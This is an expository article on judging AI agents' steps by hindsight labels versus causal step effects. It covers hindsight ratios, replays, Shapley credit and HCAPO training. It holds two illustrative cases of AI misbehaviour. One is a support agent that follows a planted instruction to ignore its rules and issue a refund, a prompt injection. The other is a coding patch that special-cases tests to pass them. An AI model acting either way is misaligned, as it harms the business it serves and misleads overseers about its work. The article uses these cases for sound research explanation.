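# Judging an AI agent's steps by what happened later, and how such judgements differ from evidence about causes

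## What hindsight labels are, and what it means for a step to cause an outcome

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to the final result. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, and it is still studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards instead of worked examples. Training a program to play a board game, for example, requires identifying which of its moves won or lost the game. The problem now also arises with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by repeatedly issuing commands and reading the results. An agent may take fifty steps to repair a piece of software, and only a final test shows whether the repair works. People who train agents want to reward the steps that helped, and people who debug them want to find the step that went wrong.

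Many methods for both purposes work backwards from the end of a run and give each step a hindsight label, meaning a score or verdict that uses information from after the step. Such a label can be easy to produce and sound convincing, yet fail to identify what made the run succeed or fail. Understanding why requires a careful account of what a cause is in a partly random process.

### How a run unfolds

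*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a run as a chain. The agent begins in a state, which consists of its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. Its policy, here a language model, gives each possible next action a probability, and the software samples one action from those probabilities. The environment sends back an observation, such as a search result or an error message, which is added to the history. The cycle repeats until the run stops, and a test then gives the run an outcome score between 0 and 1. Each action is a step. The full record of actions, observations and outcome is the trajectory, and everything before a given step is that step's prefix.

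Two runs from the same prefix can end differently because the policy samples its actions at random and the environment also varies by chance, as when web pages change or requests time out. A trajectory shows only one of the possible endings and does not show how likely that ending was.

Runs are also long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives typical lengths of 5 to 20 turns in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands, and 20 to more than 100 turns on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The text of a SWE-bench run can reach 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A verdict of success or failure provides at most one bit of information about all of those turns together. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins a run, the verdict also counts against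 dozens of sound actions after it.

Most steps in a typical run are routine, but at a few the choice greatly affects the outcome. Chenchen Zhang calls these bifurcation points and adds that they are often hard to recognise in advance. The final result does not show which steps they were either.

### The main kinds of hindsight label

Four kinds recur in the work on language-model agents:

- The final reward, copied unchanged to every step of the run.
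- A recomputed probability: a model scores each action again with the outcome in view, and an action that has become more probable gets more credit.
- A success rate: the method starts several fresh runs, or continuations, from an intermediate point in the trajectory and counts how many succeed.
- A judge's verdict: a person or another language model reads the finished transcript and marks each step.

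Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, gives every token in a run the same score, based on the run's final reward. It runs the agent several times on one task and subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. If four out of eight runs succeed, every token in a successful run gets +0.5 and every token in a failed run gets −0.5, whether the token named the right file or closed a bracket. A common version also divides by the spread of the rewards.

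The recomputed probability goes back to *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019), which starts from the outcome and works out how relevant an action was to it, whereas the usual approach predicts what an action will lead to. Its measure is the hindsight ratio, the probability of an action given the later outcome divided by its probability beforehand. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models. Its method, HCAPO, puts the successful final state into the model's prompt and has the model score the agent's actions again. *GraphHCA* (2026), a more recent related paper, notes that estimating these probabilities typically takes an auxiliary model or an extra pass through the policy.

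Chenchen Zhang's survey also covers the other two kinds. Math-Shepherd, a method for mathematical reasoning, samples several continuations after each line of a solution and marks the line as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. CriticSearch, which trains agents that search for information, uses a fixed language model as a judge. The model receives the whole trajectory and the correct answer, then grades each search.

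### Rewriting the goal instead of judging the steps

The word "hindsight" also appears in the name of a different technique, which leaves the steps alone and changes the description of the task. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for robots. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose puck misses the net on the right. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The algorithm therefore stores the episode with its original goal and again with a goal that the agent did reach, which makes the episode a success under the new goal.

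Relabelling the goal is legitimate because the goal influences what the agent does but not how the environment responds, so the record of actions and responses stays accurate under any goal. The gain can be large. In a toy task where a program must flip bits in a row to match a target, a standard learner could handle rows of up to 13 bits, but it handled rows of 50 when its goals were relabelled.

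The same can be done for language-model agents, with goals written in plain English. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) describes an agent that searches seven suppliers and identifies one just above a price cap. The agent has missed its target but has made a complete and correct comparison, so a language model can write a request that the comparison satisfies. Only the goal changes, and the trajectory stays the same. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar, called Hindsight Supervised Learning, and collects every goal that a run happened to achieve. In one example, the agent was told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It put a mug in the fridge, and the run became a demonstration of that task.

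This establishes that the run as a whole is an example of something, but not which steps in the supplier search or the kitchen made a difference. Relabelling can involve judging steps too, though. Li and colleagues also have the language model mark every action in each relabelled run as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal, and they leave the irrelevant actions out of the training signal. They need this because an agent that was pursuing one task will have done things that are no use for another. This marking is a hindsight judgement on steps, and it is open to the same doubts as any other. Ding filters too, but uses a severity weight for the whole run to discard trajectories with major reasoning errors.

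### Narrative credit and causal credit

A step gets narrative credit for having an intelligible role in an account of how the run ended, whereas its causal credit depends on how the outcome changes when the step changes. The two are easy to confuse because they often agree.

Shah gives an example in which the damage happens one step after the decision that leads to it. A customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. In the transcript, the damage happens at the call to the refund tool, so a hurried reader would blame that call. Shah considers this a category error, because the call only carries out the earlier decision. If a developer redraws the call from the same policy, with the decision already in the history, the agent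 will presumably issue the refund again, but if the developer redraws the decision, some of the new runs may end in a refusal.

The quantity behind causal credit is the step effect: the difference in expected outcome between the step taken and a stated alternative, with the prefix held fixed. For an outcome that is either success or failure, it is

effect of *a* instead of *b* = P(success | prefix, *a*, then the policy) − P(success | prefix, *b*, then the policy)

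where the bar means that somebody puts the agent in that position and executes that action. It does not mean that somebody looks through old records for runs in which the action happened to occur.

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) measures a step's effect by restoring an ALFWorld run to the moment before the step, executing either the original action or one of four alternatives, and letting the same frozen policy finish the run. This procedure is called a replay, and replays of the original action are called factual reruns. Factual reruns take more compute than reusing the recorded outcome, but they are needed because a run that failed once may succeed the next time from the same action. Comparing an alternative with the recorded failure would count that luck as an effect of changing the action.

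Papers on hindsight methods do not always distinguish the two sorts of credit. Tan and colleagues describe the hindsight ratio as a "causal filter" that amplifies pivotal actions and suppresses irrelevant ones. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) classifies measures of an action's influence by their properties, and lists the hindsight version among those that do not measure causal influence. A language model that has the good outcome in its prompt may raise the probability of an action because the action made that outcome more likely, but it may also do so for other reasons.

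### A worked example: the log and the patch

An agent has to fix a fault in a program. With probability 0.9 it first opens a log file. Opening the log does not affect what follows. Either way, the agent then picks patch A or patch B with probability 0.5 each. Patch A fixes the fault 80% of the time and patch B 20% of the time.

Suppose the agent opens the log in 900 of 1,000 runs. It applies A in 450 of those, and 360 succeed. It applies B in the other 450, and 90 succeed. In the 100 runs without the log, 40 succeed with A and 10 with B. The success rate is 50% whether the agent opens the log (450 of 900) or not (50 of 100).

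| Step | Success rate after the step | Share of successful runs that contain it | Share of failed runs that contain it | Step effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the log | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0 points, against skipping it |
| Apply patch A | 80% | 80% | 20% | +60 points, against patch B |
| Apply patch B | 20% | 20% | 80% | −60 points, against patch A |

Opening the log has high narrative credit but zero causal credit. It appears in 90% of the successes, more often than patch A does, and it fits a story in which the agent looked at the evidence, found the fault and applied the right fix. Someone who reads one successful transcript can't see that the agent would have split evenly between the patches without the log. Comparing successes with failures would reveal that the step made no difference, because the agent opened the log in 90% of the failed runs too. A method that looks only at successes,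 or at one transcript at a time, never makes that comparison.

In this example, a method that copies the final reward to every step mislabels some choices. Of the 500 successful runs, 100 used patch B, so the worse choice gets full credit in those runs. In the 100 failures with patch A, the better choice gets full blame. These errors average out over enough runs. Opening the log gets as much credit as blame, so its average is near zero, while patch A averages higher than patch B. The problem with the copied reward is noise, which is expensive to average out when a run has a hundred steps and each run costs money.

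Pignatelli and colleagues use a similar case, a small maze in which the first move alone determines the result. Every later move is part of an optimal course of action, but none contributes to the result, because any other move would have done as well.

A step can thus be correct without affecting the outcome. Opening a log before changing the code is sound practice, so a reviewer would be right to call it a good step, even though it didn't affect how these runs ended.

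A step can also affect the outcome without being an error. If the agent could see nothing that distinguished the two patches, picking B was bad luck, even though the result was 60 points worse. Chenchen Zhang separates decision errors, where the agent had enough information and chose badly, from information gaps, where it lacked information that no available action could have supplied. Exploratory actions are another group, worth taking for what they reveal even if the immediate result is poor. The outcome alone doesn't show which group a step belongs to. Benchmarks that ask for the decisive error in a failed run, a step whose correction would have made the run succeed, require judging both whether the step was a mistake and whether it changed the outcome.

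### The alternative and the rest of the run

The 60-point effect compares A with B. The effect of A is only 30 points (80 minus 50) compared with a fresh draw from the agent's own policy, which picks B half of the time. Reinforcement learning researchers call this version the "advantage", which is the expected result of an action minus the expected result of the agent's usual behaviour in the same position. The effect of A is zero compared with a third patch that also works 80% of the time. All of these figures are correct, so a claim that a step "caused" a success is incomplete without the alternative used for comparison.

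In the refund case, the refund call seems blameless because Shah redraws steps from the agent's policy, and the agent had already settled on a refund. If a developer instead blocked the call and forced a refusal, the harm would probably not happen, and the call would show a large effect. Developers can redraw a step to help find where the agent went wrong, and block it to help find where a safeguard would work.

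An effect also depends on the policy that continues the run. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of picking up a key, which is useful only if the agent later opens the door. In the log-and-patch case, suppose a better agent always applies patch A after reading the log, but still guesses when it skips the log. For this agent, opening the log raises the success rate from 50% to 80%. The action and its alternative are unchanged, but the effect has gone from zero to 30 percentage points because of what the agent does after reading the log.

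Later steps can also cancel the effect of an earlier one. Suppose patch A works in 80% of cases and patch B in 20%, whether or not the other has already failed, and the agent notices when a patch fails and tries the other. Starting with A succeeds at once in 80% of cases and on the second attempt in 20% of the remaining 20%, for a total of 84%. Starting with B succeeds at once in 20% of cases and on the second attempt in 80% of the remaining 80%, which also totals 84%. The choice of first patch changes the success rate by 60 points if the agent tries only once, but has no effect on it if the agent retries. Chenchen Zhang therefore defines the effect with two explicit settings, the distribution of reference actions and the whole procedure that follows the step, and treats a change in either as a change in the quantity being studied.

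Because the rest of the run is random, changing an early step also means that the agent makes every later choice again. Suppose an agent opened the log, applied patch B and failed. A developer goes back to the start, makes the agent skip the log and lets it continue. The agent picks its patch afresh, and half of the new runs succeed. Compared with the recorded failure, skipping the log seems to have rescued half of the runs. But when the developer repeats the original action and has the agent open the log, half of those runs succeed as well. The two sets of new runs have the same success rate, so opening the log has no effect on it. Shah warns that an early, irrelevant step can seem to have an effect because redrawing it also redraws the pivotal step later in the run.

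## Mathematical results on scoring a step by its outcome

Harutyunyan and colleagues used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, to connect the hindsight ratio to an action's success rate. The connection is exact, so a hindsight score can in principle give correct credit, but only under several conditions, some of which are hard to meet with language-model agents.

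### From the ratio to an action's value

Consider many runs from the same prefix. The share of runs that both take action *a* and succeed equals the share that take *a* times the success rate after *a*. It also equals the overall success rate times the share of successes that contain *a*. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

P(*a* | success) / P(*a*) = P(success | *a*) / P(success)

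The left side is the hindsight ratio. The right side is how many times more likely success is after *a* than on average. Multiplying the ratio by the average success rate therefore gives the success rate after *a*, which reinforcement learning researchers call the action's value.

In the log-and-patch example, the average success rate is 0.5, and the numbers come out as follows.

| Action | Probability beforehand | Probability given success | Hindsight ratio | Ratio × 0.5 |
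|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the log | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Apply patch A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Apply patch B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The last column matches the true success rates. A method that used the raw probabilities given success would rank opening the log first, at 0.9, ahead of patch A, at 0.8. Dividing by the earlier probability corrects this, because the agent opens the log in 90% of all runs, the same rate as in successful runs.

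When outcomes take more than two values, the same argument gives a weighted average of total reward, in which each run's reward is multiplied by the hindsight ratio of *a* for that reward. The average covers every run from the prefix, including those that took a different action, so a run with patch B also gives information about patch A. Harutyunyan and colleagues showed the benefit on a small chain of states where one action jumps straight to the goal and the other moves one state along. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, the standard method still estimated the shortcut's advantage poorly after a thousand runs, and the hindsight estimate was closer to the truth.

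The ratio adds no information beyond what is in the runs. Somebody with a thousand runs from one prefix can find the success rate of 0.8 after patch A by counting. The ratio becomes useful when a model learns to predict actions from outcomes across many situations and applies this to prefixes it has seen only once. Harutyunyan and colleagues expected predicting actions to be easier than modelling the environment, since there are usually far fewer actions than states. That argument is weaker for an agent whose actions are free text.

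*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the guarantee also holds only when the ratio is exact. Small errors matter most for rare actions. Suppose the policy takes an action 1% of the time and the action makes no difference, so its share of the successes is also 1%. A model that estimates that share at 2% doubles the ratio from 1 to 2. If the average success rate is 0.5, the action then appears to succeed every time instead of half the time.

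Some papers turn the ratio upside down. In *Hindsight-DICE* (2023), the earlier probability is on top, so a ratio above 1 counts against the action. This version comes from a second formula of Harutyunyan and colleagues, which averages only over runs that took the action and gives each of them the credit

(1 − P(*a*) / P(*a* | reward)) × reward

The second formula also requires that every total reward that can follow the prefix be possible after *a*. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, give a simple example where this fails. An agent chooses once between an arm that always gives a reward of 1 and an arm that always gives −2, and it picks the first arm two thirds of the time. The average reward is 0, so the arms' true advantages are 1 and −2. Each reward can come from only one arm, so P(*a* | reward) is 1 for the arm taken, and the formula gives 1/3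 and −4/3. Both values are wrong even though the ratio is exact. Runs that took the first arm never contain the reward of −2, so an average over those runs alone leaves it out. The first formula averages over all runs and gives the right values here.

### When later states give the action away

Harutyunyan and colleagues also derived a version that conditions on the state in which a reward arrives, rather than on the final reward. This is attractive for long runs because, if an action did not change the chance of reaching that state, its ratio is 1 and the reward does not count toward its credit. But a state can contain a great deal of information, some of which may concern the action itself.

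Meulemans and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where every sequence of actions leads to its own distinct state, the method becomes identical to REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of its family, which credits every action with all the reward that came after it. This happens because anyone who knows the state also knows all the actions that led to it. Given the state, each action in the run therefore has a probability of 1, and each alternative has a probability of 0. Estimating a ratio brings no improvement over REINFORCE in this case.

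Suppose the final state in the log-and-patch example includes a list of the commands the agent issued. In a successful run that opened the log and applied patch B, the log's ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and patch B's is 1/0.5, or 2. The worse patch now gets twice the average credit, whereas the success-based ratio gave it 0.4. The scores still average out correctly over many runs, because the same calculation gives patch B no credit in the runs that used patch A. Including the list therefore adds noise rather than systematic error, but the reason for using hindsight was to remove noise.

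Language-model agents are close to the extreme case, because an agent's message history lists everything it did. Files, web forms and databases also keep traces of earlier commands. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent needs a detailed description of its state to act well, but the same detail makes almost every action look necessary for reaching that exact state. This problem applies well beyond their own setting.

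Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA) conditions on less than the full state, using either the reward itself or a description of the object that produced it. The estimates remain correct on average if the description contains everything needed to predict the reward. The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting with rewards only at the end and a single decision to improve, conditioning on the reward alone gives the least noise, and noise can only grow as the description reveals more about earlier actions. In tests on artificial decision trees, state-based hindsight was as noisy as REINFORCE when no two branches shared a state, and it improved as the branches overlapped more.

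Coarser descriptions of outcomes can give credit to the wrong actions. If two different objects give the same reward, the reward doesn't show which one the agent reached, so actions that only helped with one can get credit for reaching the other. Someone has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. For a coding agent, the natural description "the tests passed" covers both a proper repair and a patch that special-cases the tests.

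### Hindsight information that the action influenced

Hindsight can also help estimate how much of a result an agent should have expected anyway. Training algorithms commonly subtract such an expectation, called a baseline, from the outcome and credit the action with the rest. The usual baseline uses only what the agent knew before it acted.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses a football match to explain why a better-informed baseline is appealing. Alice plays badly in a match with strangers, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. Alice did not know beforehand how good Megan was, so the ordinary baseline is a 50% chance of winning, and the win reinforces all of Alice's mistakes. If the baseline includes Megan's skill, the expected chance of winning is close to 100%, and Alice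 gets almost no credit. The baseline can legitimately include Megan's skill because Alice's play did not affect it.

In the theorem behind the example, Mesnard and colleagues assume that the hindsight information is independent of the action, given the situation before the action. They prove that the baseline then adds no bias and that the resulting credit is no noisier than with the ordinary baseline.

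The log-and-patch example shows why independence matters. Suppose the baseline uses the name of the patch as its hindsight information. Its value is then 80% success for runs with patch A and 20% for runs with patch B. Subtracting it leaves both patches with an average credit of zero, which removes the 60-point difference that the baseline was supposed to help measure.

When the hindsight information depends on the action, the baseline can be corrected by multiplying it by the action's probability before the information is known, divided by the action's probability afterward. This restores the right average but can add noise, and it works only if every action is still possible given the information. Knowing the name of the patch rules out the other patch, so the correction would divide by zero.

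In real agent runs, it is often uncertain whether an event was independent of the agent's action. A baseline can safely account for a timeout if the website was down for everyone. But if the agent overloaded the site with a very large request, accounting for the timeout removes the penalty for the mistake that caused it. Domain knowledge sometimes shows which information is safe to use. In StarCraft II, for example, a trainer can give the baseline the opponent's private observations at that moment. Without such knowledge, Mesnard and colleagues train a network to extract useful information from the rest of the run, with a constraint that keeps out information about the action.

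### Luck that looks like skill

Luck can come from help like Megan's or from randomness in the environment. This randomness is especially harmful when a method learns only from runs that ended well.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied systems such as Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded runs labelled with the total reward each one earned. A user specifies a high reward, and the model produces the actions that usually went with that reward in the records. The paper's simplest counterexample is a choice between three actions that the recorded policy took equally often. One always earns a reward of 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and one of them sometimes earns exactly 1. Among the runs that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took that gamble. A model that reproduces those proportions takes the gamble a third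 of the time, at an average loss of 2.5. Its average reward is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17, although the target was 1 and the safe action always earns it. More data doesn't help, because the model has learned the proportions correctly.

The hindsight ratio for the gamble is 1.0 here, since the gamble makes up a third of all runs and a third of the runs that earned 1. This ratio correctly shows that the gamble neither raises nor lowers the chance of earning exactly 1, but it covers only that reward. The gamble's large losses occur in runs that earned other rewards, so the value formula includes them only when it averages over every reward that occurred.

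When outcomes are only success or failure, learning from successes does less harm but still doesn't reach the best success rate. Suppose a developer trains the log-and-patch agent to imitate its own successful runs. Patch A appears in 80% of them, so the new agent picks A 80% of the time and succeeds in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. This is better than the original 50% but worse than the 80% it would get by always using A, because the agent also imitates the runs in which patch B happened to work. It also still opens the log 90% of the time, because imitation preserves habits that don't affect the outcome.

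Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this kind reliably reaches a goal only if the environment responds with the same probabilities in the runs that reached the goal as in all runs. Winning a gamble on a coin toss violates this condition because the coin landed favourably in every winning run. Their method, ESPER, sorts runs into groups and trains the sorter to leave out any information that would help predict the environment's chance events. It then labels each run with its group's average reward instead of its own. On three tasks with a best possible average of 1.0, ESPER raised performance from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

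According to Paster and colleagues, most standard benchmarks had hidden this problem because their environments are deterministic or nearly so. In a deterministic environment, an action sequence that worked once will work again, so a success is good evidence about the actions. In tasks that involve live websites or conversations with people, the same actions may fail the next time, so a success is weaker evidence.

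### Why later steps change the question

A person who judges a step from a finished transcript knows the outcome and every later step. Knowing the later steps changes the quantity that the judgement measures, even if those steps were unrelated to the one being judged.

Suppose a task has two independent steps, each right with probability 1/2, and one right step is enough for success. The task succeeds unless both steps are wrong, so the success rate is 3/4. Three different probabilities for the first step then follow from what the judge knows:

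- Given success, the first step was right with probability (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.
- Given success and a right second step, the probability is 1/2, the same as before the run. The second step already explains the success.
- Given success and a wrong second step, the probability is 1, because something must have produced the success.

The two steps were independent when the agent took them. They become dependent once the judge knows the result, because evidence that one step explains the result weakens the case that the other does. Statisticians call a variable with two separate causes a collider, and conditioning on a collider makes its causes dependent in this way.

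Before the run, the first step has an effect of 50 points, because getting it right raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%. With the second step held fixed, the effect is zero if that step was right and 100 points if it was wrong. All three figures are correct, but the first describes how good a choice the step was at the time, and the other two describe whether it was needed in a particular run. A judge who reads only successes will find the second step right in two thirds of them, and so will calculate an average effect of 33 points. This is below 50 because it leaves out the failures, where fixing the first step would always have saved the run.

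Holding later steps fixed causes a different distortion when the earlier step influenced them. For the better agent in the first section, opening the log raises the success rate by 30 points because the agent then always applies patch A instead of guessing. But among runs that applied patch A, 80% succeed with or without the log, so the log appears useless. The log helps only by changing the choice of patch, which this comparison holds fixed. This is post-treatment bias, a familiar mistake in medical statistics, where an analyst adjusts for something the treatment changed.

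In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply both points to language models that grade complete transcripts. Such a judge conditions on later actions and the outcome, so its verdict doesn't estimate the step effect, however capable the judge is. They predicted that blame would shift towards later steps and tested this by varying what the judge could read.

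Harutyunyan and colleagues included a theorem for runs that a learner cuts off after a fixed number of steps and completes with an estimate of the remaining reward. Meulemans and colleagues found an error in its proof that they could not easily repair. The proof wrongly treats the first action as irrelevant to a later quantity once a reached state is known. The first action and the elapsed time both influence which state the agent reaches, so once the state is known, information about the timing is also information about the action. The error affects this truncated version but not the basic formula from Bayes' rule.

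### When recorded runs identify the step effect

Bayes' rule converts one conditional probability into another, but it cannot show that the success rate among recorded runs with patch A equals the success rate if someone made the agent apply patch A. An agent might choose A mainly on easy tasks, in which case the recorded rate would be the higher of the two.

He and colleagues state when the two rates agree. Their first proposition, which concerns the step effect, needs three assumptions:

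- The record contains everything that determines the agent's state before the step.
- The random draw that selects the action is independent of the task's hidden difficulty and of all the randomness elsewhere in the run.
- The environment is replayable, so that its response follows from the action, the starting files and the recorded environmental noise.

Under these assumptions, each step is a small randomised experiment. Two runs with identical prefixes give the model the same text, so only the sampler's random draw determines which action each run takes. The task's hidden difficulty can influence that draw only through the text, which both runs share. Comparing the later success of runs that took one action with that of runs that took another therefore gives the causal effect, without any need to measure difficulty. Meulemans and colleagues similarly conclude that, when the state is complete,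 their ratio equals the one an experimenter would get by setting the action by hand.

Facts about the environment that are missing from the record don't bias the score as long as the agent couldn't see them either. The score can be biased when something outside the record influences the agent's choice. For instance, a provider might send some requests to a stronger model without recording which ones. The stronger model would pick patch A more often and also handle the rest of the task better, so patch A's score would include the benefit of the stronger model's other work.

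The proposition applies only to actions that the policy sometimes takes. If the agent always does the same thing after a certain prefix, recordings of its runs cannot show what an alternative would have done. He and colleagues found that when they restart a coding agent at a decision point, its choice varies at some points and is effectively deterministic at others. At the deterministic points, they insert a different action and actually execute it. The result then concerns an action that the agent would not have chosen, and they assume that a slightly altered version of the policy might plausibly have chosen it.

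Even when the agent varies its actions, "identified" means only that unlimited data would give the right answer. Ordinary logs rarely contain two runs with the same long prefix, let alone enough to compare success rates. He and colleagues produce the missing runs by reconstructing a prefix and restarting the agent from it many times.

### Records that omit what the agent knew

The first assumption fails more often than one might expect. Many agents use context compaction, in which the software summarises or drops old messages to save space. If the log doesn't record exactly what text the agent was given, two runs may look identical in the log even though the agent faced different situations.

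In the latest version of his survey, Chenchen Zhang proves that when a relevant variable is hidden, the records of an agent's runs can fail to show whether an action helps or hurts. In his example, a hidden coin takes the value 0 or 1. The recorded text is the same in every run, the agent's action always matches the coin, and every run succeeds. These records are compatible with a world in which the causal effect of action 1 compared with action 0 is +50 points, and with another in which it is −50 points.

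For example, an agent might have to fetch a file from server 0 or server 1. A message that the log omits names a server that has the file, and the agent always uses that server. In one world, server 1 holds all the files and server 0 holds only half of them. Always using server 1 would succeed every time, while always using server 0 would succeed half the time. In the other world, the servers' roles are swapped. Both worlds produce the same log, in which half the runs use each server and all of them succeed. No method can tell from this log alone whether choosing server 1 helps or hurts. This applies to hindsight ratios, trained scoring models and careful human readers. Collecting more runs would not help, because they would show the same pattern.

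Either a replay or a justified assumption about how the agent chose its actions, combined with records of both actions in matching states, can make the comparison valid. For replays, Zhang's companion result shows that if both branches start from the same effective state and continue under the same declared rules, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect under those rules. Reusing the same random draws in both branches can make the estimate more or less noisy but doesn't change what it estimates.

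Pasting the transcript back into the model reproduces the text, but it may not reproduce the model's exact internal state, and it does not reset files or databases. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches to find out how much they differ. He also sorts claims about credit into four tiers of evidence: experiments with restored states, comparisons of records under explicit causal assumptions, calculations inside a model of the environment, and predictive stand-ins. Probability ratios from a policy, judges' verdicts and process reward models (models trained to score intermediate steps) fall into the last two tiers unless they have been checked against continuations or experiments. Even without such checks, they can be useful for training.

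### Dividing one outcome among many steps

Developers often want to divide the credit for a whole run among its steps so that the shares add up to the final result. He and colleagues calculate the expected outcome after each step, given everything so far, and credit the step with the change in that expected outcome. Their first theorem is that these changes add up exactly to the final outcome minus the expected outcome at the start.

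In a log-and-patch run that applies A and succeeds, the forecast is 0.5 at the start and after the log, rises to 0.8 with patch A and ends at 1. The credits are 0, +0.3 and +0.2. If the run applies B and succeeds, they are 0, −0.3 and +0.8. Patch B gets negative credit even though the run succeeded, which is not possible with the copied reward or imitation of successes. The last credit in each list reflects luck, because it comes from the test result after the agent had made its choice.

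He and colleagues formally separate these two parts of each change, one from the action, compared with what the policy does on average, and the other from the environment's response. A loss in the first part suggests a need for better planning, and a loss in the second suggests a need for better tools. The changes add up for any series of forecasts that ends at the true outcome, so additivity alone proves little. Any causal claim rests on the action part and requires both the three assumptions and accurate forecasts. He and colleagues could not reliably locate individual steps with the number of restarts they could run.

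Additivity doesn't settle how to divide the credit either. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, illustrate this with a task in which the first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss does. An agent that acts at random averages 0.5 on either branch, so the first action doesn't change the running forecast and gets no credit. They argue that the first action deserves more credit in a winning run on the skill branch than in a run on the luck branch, because it allowed the last action to determine the reward.

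They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who produced it together. The method replaces steps with fresh draws from a baseline policy, one after another, and records how much the outcome drops each time. It then averages over all the orders in which it could have replaced them. A version with only two actions is small enough to work out by hand. Take a run that chose the skill branch, then the right last action, and earned 1, with random behaviour as the baseline:

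| Order of replacement | Drop for the first action | Drop for the last action |
|---|---|---|
| First action, then last | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Last action, then first | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Redrawing only the first action leads to the luck branch half the time, which lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.75. If the last action is already random, the branches are equally good, so redrawing the first action does not change the expected reward. The running forecast would give the first action 0 and the last action 0.5. The forecast and the Shapley value both distribute the same total of 0.5, and both follow from clear causal definitions. They differ because the forecast measures each action assuming the usual policy is followed afterwards, while the Shapley value also counts how the action combined with the later choices the agent actually made.

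Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that replacing the original rewards with these values during training leaves the best policy unchanged. An exact calculation would need every combination of kept and replaced steps, which is more than a million for a run of 20 steps. Their estimator samples combinations instead, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the run. It still needs a way to play out altered runs, which takes little time and computation in a small simulated task but much more when each one means restarting a language-model agent in a real software environment.

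The Shapley method also requires an assumption about what would have happened in this particular run, with its particular luck. Mesnard and colleagues distinguish this from what would happen on average. Li, Lee and Bareinboim reuse the environment's recorded response when the state and action match the original run, and draw a new one when either differs. On the luck branch, changing the last action therefore triggers a new coin toss. As a result, the action gets some credit for a single lucky win even though it had no influence on the coin, but this credit cancels out over wins and losses. If the rule kept the original toss, the action would get no credit in any run. Both rules fit the same recorded data, and no experiment can decide between them, because nobody can observe one coin toss after two different actions.

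## Training experiments with outcome-conditioned step scores

Nobody knows the exact hindsight ratio for a language-model agent, so training methods estimate it, mostly by putting the outcome into a model's prompt. Researchers usually test an estimate by training an agent on it and counting how many tasks the agent then completes. Success rates often rise, but each method changes several parts of the training at once, so researchers can't easily tell whether knowledge of the outcome caused the increase.

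### One advantage for the whole run

GRPO, which gives every step of a run the same score, is the usual baseline in these experiments. Most researchers use the version that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and call the resulting score the run's advantage.

Training then makes every action in a run more probable if the run's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If one run in eight succeeds, that run has an advantage of +2.6 and each failed run has −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

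Groups with no successful runs are common early in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, sampled runs from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on several long tasks. The model failed in 96.5% of the runs, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. Human annotators and a language-model judge still found useful signs, such as valid execution or measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions in the failed runs.

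Tan and colleagues object not only to the uniform score but also to GRPO's comparison of every step with the average result from the start of the task, because the chance of success changes during the run. An agent that has already found the right object should be compared with other agents that have also found it.

### How HCAPO scores each action

HCAPO keeps the GRPO advantage and adds a second number for each step. Tan and colleagues compute it as follows:

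1. They put the successful final state into the prompt for each earlier step, and the model that acted scores the action it took. The model generates no new text. A single pass gives the probability of every token in the action.
2. They average the logarithms of these probabilities, so that long actions don't score lower merely for being long. They divide the average by 5 and convert it back. An action whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 gets a score of 0.87.
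3. They divide the score by the mean score of all the actions in the same run.
4. They clip the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
5. They multiply it by the run's reward, after reducing the reward by 5% for each step that remained before the end. A failed run has a reward of zero, so all its steps get zero here.
6. They subtract the group's mean of these values and divide by the standard deviation.
7. In successful runs, they replace any negative result with zero, so that hindsight never counts against an action in a run that worked.
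8. They add the result to the GRPO advantage with equal weight.

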